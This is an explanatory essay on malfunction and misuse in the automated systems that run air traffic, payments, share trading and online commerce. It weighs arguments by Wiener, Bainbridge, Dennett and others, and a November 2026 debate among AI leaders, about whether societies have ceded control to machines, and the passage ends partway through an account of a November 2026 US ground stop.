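# Malfunction and misuse in the automated systems that run traffic, money and commerce

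## How automated systems run traffic, money and commerce

An automated system combines equipment and software to take in data, decide what to do using a fixed rule or a model learned from past data, and act without a person approving each action. Such systems check the routes of airliners, move money between banks, match buyers and sellers of shares, time traffic lights and direct work in warehouses. They can do harm mainly through malfunction or misuse. A malfunction is harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that departs from the system's purpose. Misuse is the deliberate use or manipulation of a system for a harmful or illegitimate end. Writers on technology disagree about which is the greater danger and about how far societies have lost control of these systems.

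### The control loop

Engineers usually describe an automated system as a loop. The system takes in data, selects an action and carries it out, and the result comes back as new data, called feedback.

A traffic signal at a crossroads works in a loop of sensing, deciding and acting. A coil of wire under the road detects the metal of a waiting car. The controller, a small computer in a roadside cabinet, compares that reading with its timing plan and switches the lights. Once the cars have moved off and the coil detects an empty lane, the controller ends the green. Nobody approves each change, but a traffic engineer wrote the timing plan, perhaps years ago, and in many cities an operator in a control room can alter it. In some other automated systems, a person must approve an unusual action before it happens, while in others people only read the logs afterwards.

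The same junction can illustrate both kinds of harm. Suppose a repair crew, working in the box at the foot of a signal pole, mistakenly connects the cable for the east–west green lamp to the north–south circuit. The next time north–south turns green, so does east–west, and drivers on both roads go. This is a malfunction. It would be misuse if the crew had done the wiring correctly and someone with a grudge later opened the box and made the same connection on purpose. Signal cabinets commonly hold a separate monitor that sets the lamps flashing if it senses two conflicting greens, but in both cases the bad connection lies beyond the point where the monitor measures. The wiring and the danger are the same in both cases, and an approaching driver cannot tell which has happened.

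### A flight plan, from filing to the controller's screen

An airline that wants to cross controlled airspace in Europe must first file a flight plan, a structured message that gives the aircraft type, speed, callsign and intended route. The airline's dispatchers choose the route, usually with planning software. The plan then goes to the Integrated Initial Flight Plan Processing System (IFPS), which EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation, runs from Haren in Belgium and Brétigny in France. Albcontrol's *ENR 1.10 Flight planning* (2026), Albania's official guidance for pilots, allows filing up to 120 hours before the aircraft is due to leave its stand and requires at least three hours' notice for flights that may face traffic-flow restrictions. FAA's *Europe*, the American regulator's notice to crews, describes IFPS as the sole source of these plans for controllers in the participating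 countries.

IFPS checks the format of the message and then compares the route with stored data on the airspace. Each segment has to exist at the planned height and be open when the aircraft would reach it. IFPS then sends one of three replies, which are described in *Preparation of a flight plan* (2026), a guide from Finland's Fintraffic. An acknowledgement means that the plan is accepted. A "manual" reply means that the plan has gone to a member of staff, usually because of a format error, and is not yet accepted. After a rejection, such as the guide's example of a route from a point called NEPEK to the same point, the airline has to change the plan and file again.

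According to EUROCONTROL's *IFPS Users Manual Wave-2.1* (2025), IFPS automatically inserts a suitable route where the airline has left a gap between two points, and for certain errors it tries a replacement segment before passing the message to staff. Staff follow written procedures, which allow them, for example, to substitute a direct leg if the aircraft's path stays the same. IFPS sends a long acknowledgement if anything was changed and a short one otherwise, and the airline is responsible for noticing which it has received. IFPS processes accepted plans again later and may suspend them if airspace conditions have changed.

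EUROCONTROL is now phasing in a more detailed electronic format that describes a flight's path in position, height and time. *EUROCONTROL Network Manager Implementation of FF-ICE* (Lalor, 2026) states that plans in this format are rechecked every 30 minutes, starting 12 hours before departure. The change may reduce the human step. *Experience & Lessons Learned From FF-ICE Implementation* (Lalor and Coliban, 2026) states that the new format has no manual reply, although Lalor's slides from two days earlier still list one.

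Once IFPS accepts a flight plan, it calculates which blocks of airspace the flight will enter and when. EUROCONTROL's *IFPS Message Distribution to ETFMS* (2025) describes how IFPS sends each control centre this data as far ahead as the centre has chosen. IFPS also sends a copy to the flow management system, which can delay departures when too many aircraft would reach the same airspace at once.

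In the United Kingdom, the flight plan goes to NATS, the company that controls most of the country's controlled airspace. A message switch distributes the plan to the control units, and at the Swanwick centre a converter called FPRSA-R translates it from the European format into one that an older computer, the National Airspace System, can read. That computer holds the map of routes and sends the flight's details to the controller in charge of each sector (NATS, 2023). Staff did most of the conversion by hand in the late 1990s, and NATS dates the largely automatic version to 2004. The Department for Transport's *NATS prioritisation* (2025) schedules the older computer's overhaul or replacement for 2031.

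Once the flight is on the screen, people take over again. A licensed controller keeps the aircraft apart and speaks to the pilots. Albcontrol reminds pilots that an accepted flight plan gives them no right to enter controlled airspace. They also need a clearance, which is the controller's permission. In the United States, software has more influence on the route. A system called ERAM can change the route the pilot filed to suit congestion or weather, and FLYING reports that controllers often have limited power to override its larger changes.

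### A bank transfer, and a share order for comparison

Suppose a customer in Britain pays a plumber £50 by phone. The payment will normally travel over Faster Payments, a network that has run day and night since 2008. Pay.UK, which operates the network, sets out the stages of a payment in *Faster Payments System Principles* (2026). The customer types the plumber's name, sort code and account number. A service called Confirmation of Payee compares the name with the one on the account. The customer then decides whether to go on, which for most payments is the last decision a person makes.

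The customer's bank then checks for funds and signs of fraud. Pay.UK does not itself require fraud checks, so each bank follows its own policy and the law. Banks hold back a small percentage of payments for investigation, and employees review some of those. The rest go straight to the network's central computers, after which nobody can revoke or recall them. The central computers reject any payment above the network's limit and redirect the money if the plumber has recently switched banks. The plumber's bank has a few seconds to accept the payment, accept it with a delay, or refuse it. Before accepting outright, it should at least have checked that the account exists and can receive the money. The customer learns the outcome within 15 seconds. If the money has gone to the wrong person, the banks can try to get it back, but any refund is a new payment in the other direction.

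The plumber can usually spend the £50 almost at once, though it can take up to two hours, according to Pay.UK's *How Faster Payments work*. No money has yet passed between the banks. Monzo's *How do bank payments work* (2016) explains that each bank keeps a running tally of what it owes and expects to receive, and the banks transfer only the difference. If one bank's customers send £3 million in a morning and receive £2.8 million, the bank owes £200,000. Banks settle these sums through accounts at the Bank of England, normally three times each banking day.

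A bank could run up a debt in the hours between settlements and then fail. To guard against this, Pay.UK caps how far a bank's outgoing payments may exceed its incoming ones, and the bank must set aside cash equal to the cap. A bank with a £50 million cap keeps at least £50 million in a separate account that it does not normally touch. If the bank cannot pay, Pay.UK can instruct the Bank of England to use that cash, and the other banks lose nothing.

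A share order follows a similar course, with even less human attention along the way. Suppose an investor asks for 150 shares at no more than £10.03 each. The broker's software checks the account and forwards the order to an exchange, where a program called a matching engine keeps a list of every unfilled order, ranked by price and then by time of arrival. If the list holds an offer of 100 shares at £10.02 and another of 100 at £10.03, the engine takes all of the cheaper offer and 50 shares of the more expensive one, for a total of £1,503.50. On a large exchange this takes a small fraction of a second, and the investor's order often comes from a program too. Payment and delivery of the shares come later, normally on the next business day in the United States. Exchange staff can halt trading and, under set rules, cancel clearly mistaken trades, but they do not review each match before it happens.

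### An online order and the cloud beneath it

When a shopper pays by card, the shop's checkout software sends a request through a payment processor and a card network to the bank that issued the card. The bank's software scores the request for fraud and approves or declines it within seconds, sometimes after asking the shopper to confirm on a phone. The shop's order software then reserves the item and picks a warehouse based on stock, distance and when the delivery van leaves.

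Inside the warehouse, another program places the order in a queue and directs a worker or a robot to the right shelf. Each barcode scan provides feedback by confirming the item and lowering the stock count by one. Some warehouses also weigh the finished parcel and divert it to a person if the weight is wrong. The carrier's software plans the van's route, and the driver handles anything the plan doesn't cover, such as a locked gate.

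To keep shelves full, software tracks the stock count as items sell and reorders when it falls to a set level. A common rule sets that level by multiplying expected daily sales by the days a supplier needs to deliver, then adding a reserve. For an item that sells 20 a day, with a five-day delivery time and a reserve of 40, the software reorders when stock falls to 140. For routine goods, the order may go out without anyone approving it. Buyers still choose what the shop sells, set the limits on automatic orders and handle the exceptions.

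Much of this software runs on computers that the shop does not own. Cloud services are computing power, storage and ready-made programs that companies rent from large data centres and use over a network. A single checkout page may depend on a rented database, a rented login service and a rented directory that tells one computer where to find another. Amazon, Microsoft and Google supply well over half of the world market, so a shop, its payment processor and its carrier can easily depend on the same provider. Banks use cloud services too, which Pay.UK accepts where this does not weaken resilience or add to the risk for the whole network. A new member that uses cloud technology should expect about a week of extra testing.

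### Critical infrastructure, spares and fallbacks

Governments call a system critical infrastructure if its loss would seriously damage a country's safety, health, security or economy. Power grids, water supply, air traffic control and payment networks are standard examples. The British government added data centres in 2024. The label generally brings closer official attention and, in many countries, legal duties to prepare for breakdowns.

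The most common preparation for failure is redundancy, a spare that takes over when the working part stops. FAA's *En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM)* describes an American air traffic system with two functionally identical channels, so that no single breakdown stops the service. NATS runs its flight-plan converter as a primary and a backup, with equipment monitoring both. An identical spare protects well against a burnt-out power supply but less well against a software mistake, since both copies contain it.

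A fallback is a manual or separate way to keep the service running when the automated system has stopped altogether. At a crossroads, it may be a police officer directing traffic. A bank whose own systems are down can use what Pay.UK calls stand-in processing, in which it accepts incoming payments and undertakes to credit them later, so other banks can keep sending them. For British air traffic, NATS keeps four hours of flight data in store, and after that staff can type flight plans directly into the older computer.

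NATS acknowledges that typing in flight plans is far slower than processing them automatically, and most fallbacks have the same weakness. Suppose software handles 300 plans an hour and staff can enter 30. Four hours of stored data allows time for a repair, but if the repair takes longer, most flights have to wait. Staff also have to remember how the manual method works. Controllers stay in practice because they talk to pilots all day, but a clerk who last entered a flight plan by hand several years ago may not be much help once the stored data runs out.

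## The argument that society has ceded control to machines

People delegate a task to a machine when they hand it over but keep the practical ability to check, stop and replace the machine. A traffic engineer who leaves a junction to a signal controller, for example, can still watch the lights, change the timing plan or ask for a police officer to take over. People cede control when they hand over the task and lose that ability in practice, even if the law or the manual still gives them the authority to intervene.

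The argument that societies have slid from delegation into ceding control has three premises:

1. Machines make the decisions on which traffic, money and commerce depend.
2. They act too fast, or too often, for people to check what they do.
3. People can no longer do the work by hand, or do without the machines.

The conclusion is that people have ceded control, and that any malfunction or misuse will therefore act at full scale before anyone can intervene.

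Letting machines make decisions is, by itself, only delegation. Their speed prevents people from checking them and often from stopping them in time, and dependence on them leaves people unable to replace them. The warning about harm at full scale requires only the premises about decisions and speed. Dependence prolongs the harm, because people who cannot do the work themselves have to wait for a repair.

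### Wiener on speed, and Samuel's reply

The speed premise goes back to Norbert Wiener, the American mathematician who founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) rejected two assumptions that many people held in the 1950s. The first was that nothing could come out of a machine that its makers had not put in, and the second was that the makers could therefore step in whenever they liked. He accepted that people might eventually understand anything a machine did, but argued that understanding it after the machine has finished cannot prevent harm, just as a driver with full authority over a car still hits the wall if he reacts too late.

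In Wiener's example from commerce, the machines need not be fast. A factory owner programs a plant to make as many bottles as possible and goes bankrupt with a huge stock of unsaleable bottles, learning too late that production should have stopped six months earlier. The owner could have switched the factory off at any time in those six months but did not know it was necessary. Wiener compared this to locomotor ataxia, a disorder in which a patient's muscles may work well but the patient cannot stand because the body sends back no information about its position. An off switch, like a healthy muscle, does not help someone who cannot tell when to use it.

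Wiener thought that machines which learn would make the problem worse. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the checkers (draughts) programs of the time could beat their programmers, using tactics the programmers had not foreseen. He also argued that anyone who starts a process too fast and too final to interrupt should be quite sure beforehand that the machine's purpose is the one they want. Many safeguards in payment systems fit this rule. Pay.UK's cap on each bank's net outgoing payments, for example, works without anyone watching individual payments.

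Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the best-known checkers program, replied in the same journal four months later. In a passage quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argued that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from the programmer's rules. He allowed one exception, "an infrequent case of malfunctioning".

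Samuel's reply is a good answer to anyone who fears that machines will form plans of their own. It does not answer Wiener's examples, because his car has no plans and his bottle factory does exactly what its owner asked. Samuel's exception also covers malfunction, and misuse needs no exception, because a machine that faithfully carries out its programmer's intentions will carry out harmful ones too.

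Samuel's own account of his program supports Wiener on speed. He explained in *Will the computer outwit man?*, a Fortune magazine feature (Burck, 1964), that the program beat him through memory, accuracy and speed. In a few seconds it made a detailed but unimaginative analysis that would have taken a person years. Nobody can check such an analysis step by step, but Samuel could still check the method by reading the rules he had written and the result by seeing who won the game.

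Samuel kept to his position for the rest of his career. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he argued that some problems that still seemed to need human intelligence should "be delegated to machines" (Samuel, 1962). Two decades later, in draft comments on Wiener's work, he called the fears "largely unjustified" and complained of people "flaying the computer for man's failings" (Samuel, 1981).

Wiener had come close to agreeing with him about human failings. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a February 1964 interview in U.S. News & World Report, Wiener called the danger "essentially intellectual laziness" and said that machines would get the upper hand only if people left the decisions to them. Both men thought any loss of control would be people's own doing, but they disagreed about how likely it was.

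Burck's article is about the same question in business. Two academics, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, had warned that people would accept a computer's tidy answers and stop making value judgements, and that military systems might react before the officers nominally in charge had time to decide. Burck thought competition would protect companies, because a firm that left its judgement to a machine would lose to smarter competitors. But competition may also reward trading firms for removing human checks, as long as the machine is mostly right, because a firm that has a person approve every order will usually be slower than one that does not.

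### What happens to the people who watch

A common answer to Wiener is to have a person watch the machine. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why this often fails. The paper mainly covers industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft flight decks. Bainbridge wrote that a designer who thinks operators are unreliable automates as much as possible and leaves them to monitor the machine and take over when it goes wrong.

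Bainbridge cites studies of attention which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on something that hardly changes. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice if the alarm fails. Making operators keep a log does not help much, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. A more basic difficulty is that companies install a computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more factors into account, so no operator can check in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether the results look acceptable. Bainbridge calls this "an impossible task" where the company installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

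Taking over from an automated system is hard because skills fade when people do not use them. A practised operator moves a process smoothly to a new level with very few adjustments, while an inexperienced one repeatedly overshoots and corrects. A skilled operator who has only monitored for a long time may now perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also tend to be called on when something is already wrong and the work demands more skill than usual. They need an up-to-date mental picture of the plant too. Bainbridge notes that manual operators may arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking control to build one, but an emergency does not allow time for that.

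Her remark about successive generations of staff matters most for the dependence premise. Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of the early 1980s, and there was some concern that the plants relied on skills that later operators could not be expected to have. Something similar has since happened at NATS, where software took over most of the work of converting British flight plans. Anyone who joined after that has had little chance to learn the work through daily practice.

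Bainbridge thought the loss was avoidable. She suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. At one plant, operators on the night shift switched the process to manual on their own initiative unless managers were present. She concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training. A company that automated to save on labour may be reluctant to pay for it.

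Her paper is five pages of reasoning supported by a modest number of studies, and it does not measure how much skill any industry has lost. The reasoning is stronger for some systems than for others. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, the machine can shut down and nobody needs to take over in a hurry. Bainbridge points out that an aircraft in flight has to be stabilised instead.

### The nineteenth-century crisis and the clueless machine

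The historian James Beniger's account of the nineteenth century conflicts with the dependence premise's suggestion that people once had these activities well under control by hand. As the technology writer Nicholas Carr summarises it in Edge's *A Crisis of Control* (2015), industry had learned to move and process goods faster than people could process information about them. The result was what Beniger called a "crisis of control", with train crashes, mismatches between supply and demand, and interruptions to government services. Automated data processing, such as the punch-card tabulator that Herman Hollerith built for the US Census Bureau, eventually restored control.

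If Beniger was right, machines took over a job that people were already doing badly. Manual control had broken down at the scale of the early railways, and it would cope far worse with modern air traffic or card payments. People can no longer do the work by hand, but nobody could ever have done it at today's volume.

Carr accepts this history but argues that information technology, once the means of control, is now what people struggle to monitor and regulate. He says a mindless machine can cause havoc through flaws in its programming or through the deliberate aims of its programmers, which correspond closely to malfunction and misuse. His example of a flaw is the faulty software at Knight Capital, a trading firm that took 45 minutes to stop it in 2012. Carr also worries that the people affected by software cannot see how it works or what its owners want from it, which leaves them open to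 surveillance and manipulation.

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (2015) described the same danger. He thought the fear of superintelligent machines resembled an urban legend and distracted people from a nearer problem, "clueless machines being ceded authority far beyond their competence". He explained how this could happen without anyone choosing it. A phone is better than memory for train times, and satellite navigation is better than most people with a map. Once a diagnostic program proves more reliable than doctors, a doctor who overrules it risks a lawsuit. Each step makes sense at the time, but together they leave people unable to manage without the machines.

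Dennett saw nothing wrong with handing over mental drudgery as long as people do not credit the machines with more understanding than they have and do not let their own skills waste away. Those two conditions come close to covering what delegation requires. He offered little evidence of how far people were already breaking them, and his claim that a collapse of the internet could destroy society within a few days is a guess. The word "clueless" fits the most advanced AI less well than it did in 2015, but it still fits most of the software that runs traffic, money and commerce. A matching engine, for example, would rank its orders the same way even if they were all mistakes.

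### Rules, switches and limits

One objection to this argument is that people write the rules and can turn the machines off. The Internet Governance Project, a research group on internet policy, makes this case in an essay on fears about AI. It argues that machines have no values of their own, so people have to set their objectives, and that machines depend on people for energy, materials and code.

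All of this is true of a traffic signal, a payment network and a stock exchange. But as Wiener pointed out, a switch is useful only to someone who knows when to press it. That person must also be able to accept the consequences. Turning off a payment network at noon would leave employees and tradespeople unpaid. Managers will hesitate to do that when they only suspect a fault, and the fault can spread in the meantime.

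The objection is stronger when it rests on limits people set in advance and checks they make afterwards. Suppose a bank handles a million payments a day and an employee needs 30 seconds to look at one. Checking them all would take more than 8,300 hours a day, or over 1,000 employees on eight-hour shifts. If software picks out the 1,000 most suspicious payments, one employee can look at them in a little over eight hours. The bank can also cap the size of any payment and study the day's totals in the evening. It then keeps a good deal of control without anyone checking every payment. But because software chooses which payments the employee sees, a fault in the scoring can hide the ones that need attention.

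The Bank of England expects to need more of this kind of control as AI agents, programs that carry out a series of actions on their own, spread through finance. In *Agents of change*, a speech for the Bank in June, Sarah Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person to approve every action before an agent takes it "is unlikely to be realistic". She suggested that finance may instead need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability, and raised the idea of kill switches that could limit or stop trading across a whole market.

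Breeden's remark is mostly about the near future, rather than an admission that people have already lost control. She says trading firms use autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research, while in shopping and payments the agents have mostly made recommendations and people have carried out the transactions. Technology firms, payment system operators and merchants are working to automate that last step, so that a customer could tell an agent to refill the fridge. Nobody has yet settled how the customer would consent to a long series of purchases, or who would pay for a wrong one. Older trading programs, however, have sent orders without individual approval for many years, so the speed premise was true of share trading well before AI agents arrived.

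### Who holds the power

The Internet Governance Project also objects to the idea that control can pass to machines. Its essay describes control at three levels. At the first, a person or machine regulates its own behaviour towards a purpose, which people supply for the machine. At the second, prices, laws and organisations coordinate many such actors without any one person directing the whole. At the third, governments can change the overall result. In a bank transfer, the fraud software regulates one bank's payments, Pay.UK's rules coordinate all the banks, and Parliament can change the law. More automation changes how the parts work, but on this view people and their institutions still hold the power.

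When a small shop moves its checkout to a rented cloud service, it can no longer inspect, restart or repair the computers, but the cloud company's engineers still can. The shop has ceded control to another company, a fact that loose talk about "society" and "machines" obscures. The same is true of much of what Carr fears from the owners of software.

Even so, an institution can have every legal power over a system and still be unable to act in time. A regulator may be entitled to halt a trading firm, but the order is not much use if the losses occur within ten minutes, before the regulator calls. The essay acknowledges that stored human intelligence can sometimes get out of people's control, and it holds the people responsible when that happens. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it does not show whether they could have prevented the harm.

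### Dependence on specialists, and machines that are safer

People have always depended on others for things they cannot do themselves. Airline passengers rely on pilots, and patients rely on surgeons. If relying on a surgeon does not mean ceding control to surgeons, relying on a payment network may seem no different.

A country's many surgeons make different mistakes and can judge one another's work, whereas thousands of copies of a program all contain the same mistake. Surgeons also train their successors by letting them practise, but if Bainbridge is right, automation takes away the practice through which a human replacement would learn. The comparison works better for the engineers who maintain the machines. Depending on Britain's flight-plan converter largely means depending on the specialists who can repair it, which is tolerable if they can finish before the four hours of stored flight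 data run out.

Another objection is that the machines may do the job better. Mills (2026) writes in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* that supporters of automation often point to self-driving cars. They argue that people ought to drive far less, if at all, once statistics show that the cars are safer than human drivers. Dennett made a similar argument about medicine, saying that doctors have a moral duty to use a machine if it makes better diagnoses than human experts.

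This objection can be correct without refuting any of the premises. People may have ceded control and be better off for it. An average also doesn't show how harm is spread over time. Suppose human drivers in a city injure 100 people a year, or about two a week. Driverless cars replace them and injure nobody for nearly ten years, until a faulty update injures 500 people in one afternoon. Over the decade the cars injure half as many people as the drivers would have, but hospitals that could treat two people a week cannot treat 500 at once. A city might still prefer the driverless cars, but it would have good reason to require that updates go out to a few cars at a time.

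### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued over a larger handover of control to machines. On 25 November Mills reported, citing unnamed sources, that many people inside Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, believed humanity should give some decisions to superintelligent AI, systems far more intelligent than people. Some employees reportedly thought it better to hand over authority safely than to fight to keep it. Mills also collected earlier remarks by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who had said in February that people would want to turn decisions over to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases".

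Rivals had already distanced themselves from such ideas. Alexandr Wang of Meta wrote three days earlier that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI called a cure for cancer in exchange for all human agency and control "a terrible sales pitch". Altman's colleague Dean Ball told Mills that many people concerned with AI safety expect a handover, though not all welcome it.

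Amodei replied the same day in a long post, which NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* reproduces in full. He said critics were confusing an AI that governs society with one that completes a task, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He rejected government by AI outright. He argued that people should not trade self-determination for efficiency, even if autocrats made better decisions than democracies, and that the same reasoning applies to AI.

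He described his view of AI completing tasks as mixed. He thought automation would save many lives, but accepted limits where it threatened serious job losses, where people could not trust the AI's work, or where people would rather do the work themselves. He did not expect it to be safe for Claude to build its own successors without meaningful human supervision or understanding. He thought governments, companies and individuals would each settle some of these cases, and that no single decision-maker should settle them all.

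The two sides may disagree less than they seem to. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) notes that Altman's statements resemble Amodei's stated position, although Axios, which published Mills's article, stood by its reporting. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with that criticism, according to *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026).

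By Amodei's distinction, the systems that run traffic, money and commerce all complete tasks, and none has been asked to govern. But some of these tasks, when a machine performs them millions of times, have effects rather like those of government. Software that delays departures shares out scarce airspace among airlines, and fraud software affects who can pay for things. They remain tasks in a meaningful sense as long as an accountable body writes the rules, can see the results and can change the rules when the results are bad. Amodei's distinction therefore depends on the one between delegating and ceding control. His condition for AI that builds AI is meaningful human supervision or understanding, which is close to the same test.

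This test is hard to apply. The Straits Times points out that Amodei did not say where the line on AI development should fall, and that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September. That figure does not settle whether Anthropic has crossed it, since people may still decide what to build and review what Claude writes. Castro also quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that within five to 20 years nobody will understand how finance, politics or science works. Harari gives no evidence for those dates. His fear would extend the speed premise, because more time to look at a decision does not help someone who cannot understand it.

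### Which premises hold in each sector

In air traffic, machines make only some of the decisions. Software accepts or rejects flight plans and can hold aircraft on the ground, but controllers and pilots decide what happens in the air. The speed premise is weak here too, because airlines can file plans days ahead and staff usually have time to deal with a faulty one, although they could not read every plan that arrives. The dependence premise holds, because people entering plans by hand can serve only a fraction of today's flights. They can keep the remaining aircraft on the ground, so the usual result is delay.

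A traffic signal controller makes every routine decision, but it works slowly enough for anyone to watch, and a police officer can replace it at a single junction. But a driverless car at speed leaves its passenger no more time to react than the driver had in Wiener's example, so the premises about decisions and speed both hold for the car.

All three premises hold for money, though a customer still decides whether to make most payments. Share trades and most Faster Payments go through before anyone could intervene, and staff could not process either by hand at anything near the present volume. People have therefore ceded control over each transaction once it is sent. They have kept some control over the totals through payment limits, caps on what banks owe each other and the power to halt trading. If these safeguards work, they limit the scale of a fault or fraud that takes effect before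 anyone can intervene.

Of the three systems, commerce has the most mixed control. Machines approve card payments, choose warehouses and reorder routine goods, while people decide what to stock and, for now, what to buy. The speed premise holds for card approvals, which take seconds. It mostly fails for physical goods, because a mistaken order for 10,000 umbrellas takes days to arrive and a buyer who notices it can cancel. Dependence varies with the size of the business and with what it rents. A small shop can count its own stock and telephone its supplier, but neither the shop nor its bank can replace a cloud provider in an afternoon.

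## What a malfunction is, tested on failures in air and road traffic

When people cannot stop a machine in time, it matters a great deal how often it malfunctions by itself. Counting malfunctions requires a definition that different people can apply to the same event with the same result. "Harmful behaviour that nobody intended and that departs from the system's purpose" is a good start, but it doesn't specify how much of a large installation counts as the system or whose idea of its purpose matters.

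### Faults, errors and failures

Reliability engineers commonly use the vocabulary that Avizienis, Laprie, Randell and colleagues (2004) set out in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. In their terms, a failure occurs when a system's service departs from correct service. An error is a wrong state inside the system that may lead to a failure, and a fault is the cause of the error.

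An engineer is setting the green light for a pedestrian crossing on a road 12 metres wide. Most people walk at about 1.2 metres a second, so the engineer decides on 10 seconds but types 6 into the timing plan by mistake. The wrong number is a fault. It lies dormant until the new plan takes effect at midnight, when the controller loads 6 into its timer and the fault produces an error. The failure comes in the morning, when someone presses the button and the light turns red while they still have almost five metres to cross. A controller that rejected any crossing time under eight seconds would have detected the error before it caused a failure.

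When a part fails, the system that contains it has a fault. A power supply that burns out has failed, and the signal controller that relies on it has a fault. If the controller has a spare power supply, it keeps working despite the fault, and drivers see nothing unusual.

Tracing the chain backwards is harder because it has no natural end. Avizienis and colleagues define a fault as the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, so somebody has to decide where to stop looking. An investigator at the crossing might stop at the wrong digit, at the lack of a second person to check it, or at the manager who cut the checking to save money. All three answers can be true. People who expect a lawsuit will tend to prefer a cause for which someone else is responsible.

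The scheme covers sabotage as well as accidents because it classifies every fault partly by whether somebody introduced it maliciously. As with the miswired traffic signal, the chain can be the same in both cases, and only the intentions of the people involved distinguish malfunction from misuse.

### Whether software can malfunction

A kettle malfunctions when its heating element burns out, because it can no longer do what its maker designed it to do. Software does not wear out, and a program that contains a mistake carries out that mistake exactly. If a program always follows its code, it is hard to see how it could malfunction.

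Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) address this puzzle in *On Malfunctioning Software*. They say an item "dysfunctions" when it sometimes or always fails to do its job, like a kettle that no longer boils water. It "misfunctions" when it may do its job but also has unintended and undesirable effects, like a kettle that boils water but gives its owner an electric shock. They also distinguish an individual item from its type. One kettle can fall short of a good design, but they argue that a copy of a program cannot, so if it does the wrong thing, the design itself is wrong. They conclude that software can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction.

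This is convincing for a program on its own. But a driverless car or an air traffic network is a combination of equipment, software and settings that people put together for a purpose, and it can fall short of that purpose even if every instruction runs correctly. Avizienis and colleagues would class the programmer's mistake as a development fault. The philosophers could reply that the designers went wrong, not the software. That may be a fair way to assign blame, but it does not tell a passenger whether the system works.

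Their distinction still helps explain why an identical backup gives little protection against a software mistake. It is less useful for systems that learn from data. Nobody writes a rule for each situation a driverless car may meet, so the car is following its code in everything it does, even when it drives badly.

### Specification, intention and need

An engineer can judge a system against its written specification, against what its designers and operators intended, or against what its users need. These standards can lead to different judgements of the same pedestrian crossing. If the signal plan specifies 10 seconds but a fast-running timer allows only 6, the crossing fails all three. If the engineer typed 6 into the plan by mistake, the controller meets its specification but not her intention. If she deliberately chose 10 seconds and the controller provides them, the crossing meets both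 the specification and her intention, but not the need of a man who walks at 0.8 metres a second and takes 15 seconds to cross.

The specification is the easiest of these to check, and it suits contracts. But if it were the only test, a mistake in the specification would not count as a malfunction. Avizienis and colleagues avoid this by also counting a service as a failure when it follows a specification that did not adequately describe what the system was for. Need is too broad a test. The slow walker has a real complaint, but it is about the engineer's decision, and a new controller would not help him. Wiener's bottle factory also did what its owner asked, although he needed something else.

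Intention fits best, though it too has weaknesses. People can change their account of what they intended after something goes wrong, so the best evidence is what they wrote, tested or promised beforehand. Intentions can also be too ambitious. If a company intends its cars never to crash, every crash would be a malfunction, including one in which a drunk driver hits a parked car.

A malfunction is therefore more fully defined as unintended harmful behaviour in which a system fails at a task its designers or operators gave it, under conditions in which they meant it to work. Harm includes delay and lost money as well as injury. By this definition, the mistyped crossing time is a malfunction, but the 10 seconds the engineer chose on purpose are not.

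### The American ground stop of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026 the FAA stopped departures across the United States for more than four hours, the longest nationwide ground stop since 11 September 2001. The trouble began in the network that carries radio and radar signals between controllers and remote sites. L3Harris, a defence contractor, owns and runs this network and has been replacing its copper lines with optical fibre. The work includes installing a device that connects older equipment to newer digital lines. Juniper Networks, part of Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE), makes the device.

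The FAA's head, Bryan Bedford, explained the sequence to a House committee on 1 December, according to Scripps News' *FAA leader explains how faulty technology in Arkansas disrupted air traffic*. Technicians first tried to install the device at a radio site in El Dorado, Arkansas, on 21 October, but failed. On 13 November a technician tried again, unaware that the main fibre line had a fault. The fault kept the device from configuring itself properly, and he eventually forced the installation through. A flood of messages then spread from a backup copper line across the network.

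The flood came to about 200 to 250 connection attempts a second, which would be a minor load for a modern network. But the routers that received it, which direct data between sites, were Cisco models made in 2001. The FAA said they should have been replaced in 2006, according to The Straits Times' *US probes why a router installation sparked mass flight grounding*. When the El Dorado device came on, a similar one that L3Harris had installed about three weeks earlier at a radar site in Amarillo, Texas, also began flooding the network.

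Controllers at Indianapolis Center were the first to notice the problem, when they had trouble reaching flight crews, according to Tom's Hardware's *Two HPE Juniper network routers grounded all US flights on Friday*. Radio and radar signals became unreliable at 17 of the 22 US en route centres, which direct aircraft at high altitude, and at several facilities that handle traffic near airports. The trouble began at about 3.30 p.m. Eastern time, according to MeriTalk. The ground stop lasted from 3.54 to 8.15 p.m., according to IBTimes UK's *FAA Investigates Routers in Two States After Nationwide Flight Halt*.

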